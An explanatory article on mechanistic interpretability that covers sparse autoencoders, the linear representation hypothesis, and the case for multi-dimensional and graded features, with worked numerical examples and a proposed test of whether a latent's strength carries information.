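# Multi-Dimensional and Graded Features in Neural Network Interpretability

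## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does its task well, but it doesn't label what the resulting calculations do. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a bridge", and for the mathematical form in which the network represents them. Since about 2022, the prevailing view has been that each feature is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and that the network's internal state is a sum of a few such directions. The sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for finding these directions, has this assumption built into its design.

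### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token position a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one position for a particular input. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

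Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately by applying a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and a second linear map. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the activation is a running sum of the earlier sublayers' outputs, called the *residual stream*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a direction added by one sublayer therefore remains in the sum until a later sublayer cancels it.

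There is no reason to expect each coordinate of an activation in the residual stream to stand for one feature. An engineer could apply an invertible linear transformation to all the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and have a model with identical outputs but quite different coordinates. The coordinates inside an MLP, here called neurons, are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Even so, many neurons match no single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*.

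### Concepts as directions

If coordinates are the wrong unit, a feature might still lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates. This idea became popular with word vectors, the lists of numbers that early language models used to represent individual words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" would then be a gender direction that also works for other pairs of words.

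Researchers still disagreed about how general the pattern was. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one. The arithmetic worked well for some relations and poorly for others, and scores depended on the test set.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the scattered observations into a general account. They call a representation linear if every feature i has a direction Wᵢ of its own, and if several features with values x₁, x₂ and so on together produce the activation

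x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input; only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. The authors expect this format because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, whereas reading a nonlinear code would take several layers. They offer this as an intuition about efficiency and acknowledge that nonlinear codes are possible.

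A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, the number of which grows exponentially with n. Measuring a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. This interference is usually small if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

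Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Each artificial feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Its last step was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

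In an opposed pair, a single number holds two features, one along +1 and the other along −1. If the feature at +1 has the value 0.7 and the other is absent, the stored number is 0.7. The readout for the feature at +1 returns 0.7, while the readout for the other returns −0.7, which ReLU turns into zero. When both features are present, they partly or wholly cancel and the network loses information, but this is rare when features are sparse. Shi and colleagues note that as sparsity increases, a ReLU readout recovers both features almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

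These were toy networks with features that the experimenters had made up, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Others still found the account persuasive enough to build on.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that grew out of this work is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two assertions that it has historically contained:

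- Every feature is one-dimensional. It lies along a line, so a single number gives its value.
- Every activation is a sparse sum of features, with only a few of a very large stock contributing on any one input.

The claim that activations are sparse sums of features is independent of the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accept the first but dispute the second, citing evidence such as the representations of the days of the week, which lie on a circle in a plane.

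Papers that invoke the hypothesis are often unclear about how much they claim. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong version, on which all features are directions, and a weak version, on which some are. They find that most references to the hypothesis amount to the weak version, which is hard to refute, whereas one solid counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. They also counted 11 new papers that use the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A large share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods and do not test it.

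Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis is really several hypotheses. "Gender is linear" may mean that a constant offset separates paired words, that a weighted sum of coordinates predicts gender, or that gender is one term in a sum that makes up the activation. These claims are about different mathematical objects, and evidence for one need not support another. Yao, Li and Liu add that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional, since a plane in activation space is as linear as a line.

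### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model the feature directions are unknown, and researchers must infer them from activations alone. A *featuriser* is any method that decomposes activations into candidate features. The standard one is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network trained to reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons.

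The SAE first multiplies an activation x by an encoder matrix E, adds a list of biases e and applies ReLU:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

The result f is a list much longer than x, and it should be mostly zeros. Each entry belongs to one *latent*, and its size on a given input is the latent's strength. A latent "fires" when its strength is above zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results together with a constant offset b:

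x̂ = Df + b

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over the data:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The remaining term, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of all latents multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. The columns of D have length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The penalty is needed because, with more latents than dimensions, the same activation can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. It favors sums with few active latents.

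In a small worked example, activations have three coordinates and the SAE has four latents. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, b is zero, and the activation is x = (3, 0.2, 1).

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | Bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
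| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.96 | −2.0 | 0 |

Latent 4 has a large dot product mainly because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1. This is interference, and the bias of −2 removes it by lowering the sum to −0.04, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder computes 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.5, 0, 0.5). The reconstruction differs from the activation by (0.5, 0.2, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.54. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the loss is 0.84.

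More training would raise the strength of latent 1, because the error would fall faster than the penalty rose, but the strength would stay below 3. For that latent alone the loss is (3 − f)² + 0.1f, which is smallest at f = 2.95. The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate strengths even when it has found the right latents, an effect called *shrinkage*. Shi and colleagues describe several later designs that address shrinkage or avoid the penalty. A gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and penalizes only the firing. A JumpReLU SAE leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps the k largest values on each input. In the example above, k = 1 would keep only latent 1, giving a reconstruction of (2.5, 0, 0) and an error of 1.29.

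The method scaled to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so 34 million latents do not amount to 34 million features. This is also a reason to distinguish "latent" from "feature". The 2023 and 2024 papers call the units of an SAE "features", while "latent" leaves open whether a given unit corresponds to anything in the model.

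### How latents get their labels

Training yields unnamed directions, so researchers name a latent by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages on which the latent is strongest. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages. For one latent, these examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers name the latent after the bridge.

Millions of latents are too many for people to describe, so a language model has to do it. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose recorded latent activations over 10 million tokens. For each sampled latent, they showed Llama 3.1 a set of 40 passages from all levels of activation strength and asked it to describe the latent. They then gave Llama 50 passages on which the latent fires and 50 on which it does not, and had it sort them using only the description.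 A description scores well if the sorting is accurate. Good scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Labels also depend on dictionary size because of *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents in one SAE divide up what a single latent covers in another, usually smaller, SAE.

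### Four other tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting activations with thousands of dimensions along the first two of these directions may reveal a line, a cluster or a curve.

A linear probe predicts a named property from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. If the probe predicts well, the activation contains the property in an easily readable form, though the model may never use it.

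Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from a run of the same model on a different input. If the output shifts towards the other input's output, the replaced part carries information that the model relies on.

Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations. The simplest method adds a multiple of some direction to the activations at one layer. If the output changes as expected, that is evidence that the direction has a causal role.

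Probes and steering vectors are not interchangeable, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao and colleagues show that they transform differently. If an invertible matrix A is applied to activation space, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w for its predictions to stay the same. In practice, the best direction for predicting a behaviour also often differs from the best one for controlling it, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call the predict/control discrepancy in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. A successful probe does not by itself show that a network has learned to represent a property, since many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights.

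### Where the on/off reading enters

The equations above allow a feature to have more than two states. Elhage and colleagues used artificial features that could take any value from 0 to 1, and the strengths in an SAE are continuous. Yet researchers commonly discuss features as present or absent, for several reasons.

Some theoretical work treats features as binary. Wattenberg and Viégas write an activation as a weighted sum of features and say that a feature's weight is sometimes "just presence or absence"; when they analyse how features combine, they draw each weight as a 0 or a 1. The best-known formal treatment of the linear representation hypothesis, by Park and colleagues, uses binary concepts that pairs of words can express, such as male and female or English and French. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises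 the reliance on word pairs as restrictive, because concepts like truthfulness have none. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which proposes an explanation for why linear representations arise, also gives every concept the value 0 or 1. Its definition requires that switching a concept from 0 to 1 always move the representation in the same direction, but the distance can be anything above zero, so the definition doesn't capture how strongly a concept is present.

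Some evaluation methods also ignore how strongly a latent fires. The sorting task used to score a latent's label has only two answers, fires or does not fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, treats each latent as a binary classifier that fires whenever its strength exceeds zero, although the features in its data have magnitudes. Researchers also describe latents by how often they fire, which leaves out the strength of each firing. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, calls a latent dense if it is active more than 10% of the time.

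The on/off reading also has some empirical support, since weak firings are often hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script when the latent was barely active, compared with 98% when its strength was above 5. This suggests that the latent has one meaning, "Arabic script", and that the low end of its range is noise. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They expect very weak firings to mean little, and report that setting strengths below a threshold to zero can make a latent more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

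The proposed explanations for weak firing support the on/off reading less than the practice of thresholding suggests. Weak firing might come from interference or a badly trained SAE, in which case little is lost by discarding it. But it might also reflect how confident the model is that the concept applies, or how central an example the passage is. In those cases, the strength is information that a yes/no label omits.

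Strength affects how accurate the reconstruction is. In the worked example, replacing the strengths 2.5 and 0.5 with 1 and 1 changes the reconstruction to (1, 0, 1) and raises the squared error from 0.54 to 4.04. An SAE trained from the start with binary strengths would do better than this crude rounding. Quirke and colleagues built such SAEs because of a concern opposite to Templeton's. They worried that an ordinary SAE can encode uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each active latent, which a label based on the strongest examples would never reveal.

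## What the standard picture assumes, and how to define a multi-dimensional feature

Researchers who describe a network's features as on/off directions are making several claims at once. At least five of them can be separated:

- Features add. When several are present, the activation is the sum of what each one contributes.
- Each feature has one dimension.
- Strength carries no information beyond whether the feature is present.
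- The values of a feature lie on a line or fill a flat subspace. They do not follow a curve.
- Every computation runs through features that a person could name.

### How each assumption can fail

A network can represent a combination of properties without adding together a vector for each property. Suppose it sees red and blue squares and circles, and gives each of the four combinations its own direction, perpendicular to the other three. Changing a red square to blue then moves the activation in a different direction from changing a red circle to blue, so no set of colour and shape vectors can be added to produce all four combinations. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, discusses this kind of code and points out that a linear probe would still predict "red", although the network is better understood as having no red feature.

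A network might need more than plain addition to represent which features belong together. If it only summed features for color and shape, a red square beside a blue circle would give the same activation as a blue square beside a red circle. Wattenberg and Viégas survey proposed mechanisms for distinguishing such cases and leave open which ones networks use. But addition is enough if each of the four combinations of color and shape counts as a feature. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

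A network needs more than one dimension to track the probabilities of three outcomes. The probabilities sum to one, so two numbers determine all three, and the possible values fill a triangle. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on a transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process with unobserved internal states. The transformer represented next-token probabilities in a fractal pattern, which they call a clear example of a necessarily multi-dimensional feature.

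A person's year of birth needs only one direction, and a network can add it to other features like any other term. A yes/no label such as "has a year of birth" would nevertheless miss the year, so here only the assumption about strength fails. (Codes that tell items apart by magnitude alone violate it more drastically.)

Temperature is also a single quantity, but a model need not represent its values along a straight line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, varied the temperature mentioned in a prompt and found that the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B followed a curve. Whether this curved feature is still one-dimensional depends on how one counts dimensions. Its *intrinsic* dimension is one, because one number fixes the temperature. Its *ambient* dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the curve, which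 is at least two because the curve does not fit on a line. A circle likewise has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle fixes a point on it, and an ambient dimension of two. "Multi-dimensional feature" normally refers to the ambient dimension.

The assumption about names could fail even if all the others held. In his essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a variable that counts the passes through a loop in some internal procedure. The count could have its own direction and combine with everything else by addition. But it would correspond to nothing in the input or output, and a researcher who read the passages on which it was strongest would probably not work out what it was.

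### Linearity as addition and scaling

Researchers use the word "linear" for claims of different strength. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three such claims. Linear separability requires only that flat boundaries can separate a concept's values. Directional linearity requires that changing one value into another always moves the activation in the same direction. Additive linearity requires that the change is always the same vector, whatever else is in the input. In the four-direction code for coloured shapes, red is separable from blue, but colour is neither directionally nor additively linear.

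Separability alone may be of little use to the rest of the network. Suppose one weighted sum of the coordinates is positive when property A is present and negative when it is absent, and another does the same for property B. Suppose also that a neuron in the next layer has to detect when both properties are present by adding the two sums and comparing the total with a threshold. If the sums vary in size from 0.1 to 10, the total can be 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 when only A is present and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 when both are, so no threshold works for every input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) therefore defines a stricter notion, ε-linear representation, in which a weighted sum plus a constant must return the feature's value to within a small error ε on every input. If the values are 0 and 1, the total is at least 2 − 2ε when both properties are present and at most 1 + 2ε otherwise,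 so a threshold of 1.5 works for any ε below 0.25.

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, returned to that paper's definition of linearity in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), after the work of Engels and colleagues had convinced him that it was unclear. It had run together the claim that features are one-dimensional objects and the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He reserves "linear representation" for the mathematical claim, which has two parts:

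- Composition as addition: the representation of several features together is the sum of their separate representations.
- Intensity as scaling: a more intense feature has the same representation multiplied by a larger number.

Neither part mentions dimension. A multi-dimensional feature can therefore be linear, but its geometry has to meet certain conditions. For addition, it is sufficient that the subspace of each feature be perpendicular, or nearly so, to those of the others. Scaling constrains the shape more. Every point on the feature's manifold must lie on a ray from zero, along which the meaning stays the same and only the intensity changes. Changes of meaning are then changes of angle. If the days of the week lie on a circle, moving around it turns Tuesday into Wednesday, and moving outward makes Tuesday more intense. (A constant offset may shift the zero point, so the rays need not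 meet at the origin of activation space.)

Olah considers mathematical linearity much the deeper of the two claims. A layer's weights form a matrix W, and W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, so researchers can follow each term of a sum through the weights separately, whether the term is a point on a line or on a plane. Most existing methods would need little change if features were multi-dimensional, but researchers would have to rethink even how to read weights if features did not add. The evidence from probes and steering also holds under the new definition, because both methods usually target one property chosen in advance, such as "Tuesday", and that property still has a direction, its ray.

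Intensity as scaling is the more doubtful of the two conditions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates features that code for presence from features that code for a value, and reports signs that some networks store trigonometric values along directions. Doubling a stored cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. Neither result is a more intense version of the original, and doubling a year of birth doesn't produce a more intense version of it either. Such features can satisfy composition as addition but not intensity as scaling, so "graded" may mean either that a feature has degrees of intensity or that its position on a line represents a value.

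Reading values off a manifold is also difficult because neighbouring points on it are nearly parallel, so a readout tuned to one also responds to the other. A network that must distinguish them may need a more contorted shape than the feature's topology suggests. A researcher who sees a clean circle in the first two principal components and dismisses the rest as noise might therefore discard part of how the network encodes the feature. Olah considered requiring that a linear function recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, a condition similar to ε-linear representation, but he was not sure how to formalise it. He was also not at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

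### When a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible

Olah's account allows for multi-dimensional features but does not give a precise test for distinguishing a multi-dimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that often occur together. Engels and colleagues propose such a test. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs, and call the feature active on that subset. For example, a function that gives every integer token its numerical value is a one-dimensional feature active on integer tokens. Since some inputs are more common than others, the values of f have a probability distribution, and the test depends only on this distribution.

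A feature is *reducible* if a rotation R and a shift c turn it into Rf + c = (a, b), where a and b are shorter lists that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

- The distribution is *separable*: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Knowing a reveals nothing about b.
- The distribution is a *mixture*: p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. On a fraction w of the inputs only a varies, and the remaining inputs occupy a region that does not overlap with this part.

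If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is *irreducible*. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair. They regard the two as independent facts about a place, even though both occur whenever a text names one. (The independence is only approximate, because real places are not spread evenly over the globe.) Their example of a mixture is dog breed in a one-hot code, where each breed has its own axis and is zero on all the others. Poodle and beagle then never occur together, and the feature splits into one on/off direction per breed.

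Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes/no question with two indices. The *separability index* uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if they are independent:

S(f) = the minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations

A low value means that some rotation makes the parts nearly independent. Suppose a network places the four seasons, all equally common, at the corners of a square. If the axes are parallel to the sides, each coordinate takes two values and all four combinations are equally likely, so I(a; b) = 0. By this definition, the seasons are two independent on/off features rather than one two-dimensional feature.

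Seven equally common weekdays at the corners of a regular heptagon are far from separable. At most angles of rotation, either coordinate identifies the day, so the two coordinates share log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The shared information is lowest, at 1.95 bits, when one axis passes through a corner and the other six corners form pairs with equal values on that axis. For real activations, which are noisy clouds of points, Engels and colleagues estimate the index by sorting a two-dimensional projection into a 40-by-40 grid and trying 1,000 angles.

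The *ε-mixture index* measures how often a feature can be zero along some axis while it is active:

M(f) = the maximum over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε·r )

Here v is a direction, c is an offset, and r is the root mean square of v·f + c, so "near zero" is measured relative to the typical size of the projection. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. In two dimensions, the index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow strip, and a high value suggests a mixture.

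In a one-hot code for the weekdays, let v be Monday's axis and c = 0. The projection is 1 on Monday and 0 on the other six days, so its root mean square is √(1/7) ≈ 0.38. With ε = 0.1, the strip extends 0.038 on either side of zero and contains six of the seven values. If the days are instead the corners of a heptagon, the strip contains at most two of them, because the line v·f + c = 0 passes through at most two corners and the strip is too narrow to include a third.

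| Arrangement of equally common values | Where the strip lies | ε-mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days, each on its own axis | At zero on one day's axis | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Seven days on a regular heptagon | Along a line through two corners | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| All points of a circle | Just inside the edge | 0.22 |

Both codes for the week let a network tell all seven days apart, but they differ in whether the days share dimensions. The continuous circle scores lower than the heptagon because it has no corners where probability concentrates. The definition does not require continuity, as Engels and colleagues note, though continuity would lower the index.

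When Engels and colleagues applied the indices to groups of SAE latents from GPT-2, circles for days, months and years were among the high scorers. But both indices are statistics of the activations, and they acknowledge that the definition does not refer to how the network uses those activations. Statistical dependence and joint use can each occur without the other. Latitude and longitude could be independent in the data while the network combines them to calculate the distance between two cities. Two properties could also be strongly correlated in the training text although separate parts of the network use them for separate purposes.

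In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a causal definition instead. For a fixed set of prompts and a fixed way of reading the answer, a subspace is a *representation space* if replacing an activation's component in it with the component from any other prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. The representation is multi-dimensional if the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension. They did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires choosing a task, whereas the statistical definition allows a search for features that nobody has thought of in advance.

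### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues extend the superposition hypothesis by replacing the single number that multiplies each direction with an irreducible feature of a few dimensions. Under their *multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis*, the activation x for an input t is

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + …

Each fᵢ(t) is a short list of values and is zero when the feature is inactive. The matrix Vᵢ maps that list into activation space. As before, the features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. Their subspaces are δ-orthogonal, meaning no unit vector in one has a dot product larger than δ with any unit vector in another. If every list contains a single number, this reduces to the ordinary hypothesis.

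The multi-dimensional hypothesis is stricter than the ordinary one in that it requires grouping dependent coordinates into one feature, so that different features are roughly independent. The ordinary hypothesis can describe the same activations, since any two-dimensional feature is a sum of two one-dimensional ones, but it allows unknown dependencies among those terms.

Planes also take up more room than lines. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d, but the exponent they can guarantee is proportional to d/k², where k is the dimension of the largest features. Going from lines to planes therefore cuts the guaranteed exponent to a quarter. If this lower bound is close to the true capacity, training should favour packing each feature into as few dimensions as possible. But their upper bound is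 much higher, and the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum dimension.

### Adding the shape of the feature

A subspace does not determine where in it the values lie. A ring and a filled disc span the same plane. Bhalla and colleagues include the shape in their *additive mixture of manifolds*, which writes the activation as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each mᵢ is a point on a smooth, bounded manifold Mᵢ, and fᵢ maps that manifold into activation space. The sum runs over the few manifolds that are active on the input. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, so each term is a number multiplied by a fixed direction. Otherwise, each manifold has its own intrinsic and ambient dimension. Superposition begins when the sum of the ambient dimensions exceeds the dimension of the activation space.

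Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents colours roughly on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other coordinate. The two counts differ here because two coordinates specify a colour, but the surface spans three dimensions. Nearby points correspond to similar colours, so distance carries information that a list of separate directions leaves out.

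This model keeps Olah's condition that features add but drops the condition that intensity is scaling, since a manifold need not contain a ray through each of its points. It can therefore include a feature that codes for a cosine or a year. However, the model gives less guidance on how to count features. Two independent circles in perpendicular planes add up to a torus, a doughnut-like surface in four dimensions, which could be described as either two manifolds or one. Under the reducibility test, it counts as two.

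Bhalla and colleagues introduce the model as a precise setting in which to analyse SAEs, and do not claim that networks obey it. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. They observe curved, low-dimensional arrangements of points, and it is a working assumption that these satisfy the strict geometric definition.

### The objection that every feature can be redescribed

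A defender of one-dimensional features can accept the geometry but deny that it matters. They could treat a point on a circle as two one-dimensional features, one for each coordinate, or give each weekday its own direction and let only one of the seven be active at a time. Olah thinks that any multi-dimensional feature can probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and compares a linear multi-dimensional feature to an infinite, continuous family of rays.

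The two coordinates of a circle make poor features, though, because neither means anything alone. Any rotation of the axes gives an equally good pair, and in every pair the value of one coordinate limits the other to at most two values. The separability index measures this dependence. When one pair of axes is clearly better than the rest, as with the four seasons on a square, the objection is right and the one-dimensional description is more natural.

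Seven separate directions, one for each day of the week, are harder to dismiss because each has a meaning. Olah proposes testing whether the representation is continuous. If the activation for "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single feature with a range of values over seven features that happen to be close together. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model Mistral 7B. The activations for "very early" and "very late" on a given day shifted along the circle towards the day before and the day after. One-dimensional features can still explain this if two latents fire together in varying proportions, but then the proportions carry information that is missing from both latents' labels.

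*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives a different reason for the objection. Its experiments produced ordered circles, like those for the months, when a network compressed and reconstructed features that were one-dimensional by construction. A circle can therefore be a by-product of how a network packs twelve separate features, so finding one does not show that the network treats the months as a single variable.

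The objection is correct in one respect, since a large enough set of directions can approximate any shape. But because this is true of every geometry, it isn't evidence that the one-dimensional description is correct. A researcher loses little by describing seven isolated points with seven directions. Hue requires more directions as the required precision increases, and the researcher still has to work out separately that they form a ring.

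### Whether networks decompose into features at all

Researchers who replace directions with subspaces or manifolds still assume that a network has distinct features, which Smith questions. He accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong version, that all or nearly all features are directions. Researchers often combine the strong version with *monosemanticity*, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe a network completely.

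Smith argues that a larger SAE dictionary can hide structure that a smaller one reveals. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes that combine freely. Six directions are enough, one for each colour and each shape, but an SAE with more than six latents may instead learn the nine combinations. Its dictionary would then hide the fact that colour and shape vary independently. In the limit, a dictionary could have an entry for every data point.

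Smith's more radical argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from *tacit* ones, where a system behaves as if it knew something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. If we explain how a player finds a legal chess move by positing a picture of the board in the player's head, we still have to explain how the player finds a move on the picture. At some point there must be a process that works without consulting another representation. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it selects one move over another after a search 200 moves deep, some variable will record the choice, but perhaps none will record the reason.

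The example is weak evidence about activations. AlphaZero's search is a conventional program that repeatedly calls the network, so its reasons may be missing from the activations because the network did not do the searching. Smith uses the case only to prove that tacit computation is possible, and concedes that he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He also concedes that researchers have found many directions that reliably control behaviour, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

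Readers of the essay asked how anyone could test the strong hypothesis. If a researcher fails to find interpretable directions, the network may lack them, or it may have directions that mean nothing to people, and one commenter doubted that any present method could distinguish these cases. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that does not fit the feature model would count against the hypothesis, and he cited the circles found by Engels and colleagues as a case against independent one-dimensional features. He added that widening the definition of a feature could save the hypothesis, but only by adding epicycles. Multi-dimensional features widen the definition in this way. They are an improvement rather than an epicycle if they predict something that single directions do not, such as where "midnight on Tuesday" will fall.

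In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He now thinks that a regress defeats any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature understands the concept. This is an argument against treating a labelled feature as a full explanation. It is a weaker argument against the more modest view that layers pass variables to one another as directions or subspaces. Smith finds that view more defensible but remains sceptical of it.

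How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to use the features for. The weak hypothesis is enough to justify searching for an example of worrying behaviour, since the researcher needs to find only one explicit representation of it. But a researcher who hopes to certify a model as safe by checking every feature needs the strong hypothesis, because a catalogue of manifolds would miss tacit computation just as a catalogue of directions would.

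## Testing whether a feature's strength carries information

An SAE gives each latent a number on every input, so researchers can test whether that number holds anything beyond presence without first settling how many dimensions features have. The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, collect the inputs on which the latent fires, and sort them into bins from weakest to strongest.
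2. Score the latent's label separately in each bin.
3. Replace the strength with one fixed value wherever the latent fires, and leave the zeros alone. The best choice is the mean strength while active, since it minimises the squared error.
4. Measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Then run the model with the altered reconstruction in place of the activation, and measure the rise in cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction.
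5. Name a quantity that the strength might encode, such as a date or a degree of certainty, and check whether strength predicts it among the inputs on which the latent fires.

Reconstruction error alone can make a graded latent look binary. Suppose a latent's strength, when it fires, is 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often, and we replace all four values with their mean, 2.5. The mean squared error is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.25, and the mean square of the original strengths is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5. The fixed value therefore leaves only 17% of the mean square unexplained, even though it removes all the variance among the active strengths, which is also 1.25. If the four values stood for four degrees of certainty, the replacement would erase the distinction between them.

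The relative error is even smaller if the same four steps sit further from zero. With strengths of 11, 12, 13 and 14, replacing each with the fixed value 12.5 leaves under 1% of the mean square unexplained but loses just as much of the information the strengths encode. The procedure therefore needs a probe for a named quantity as well as a reconstruction score.

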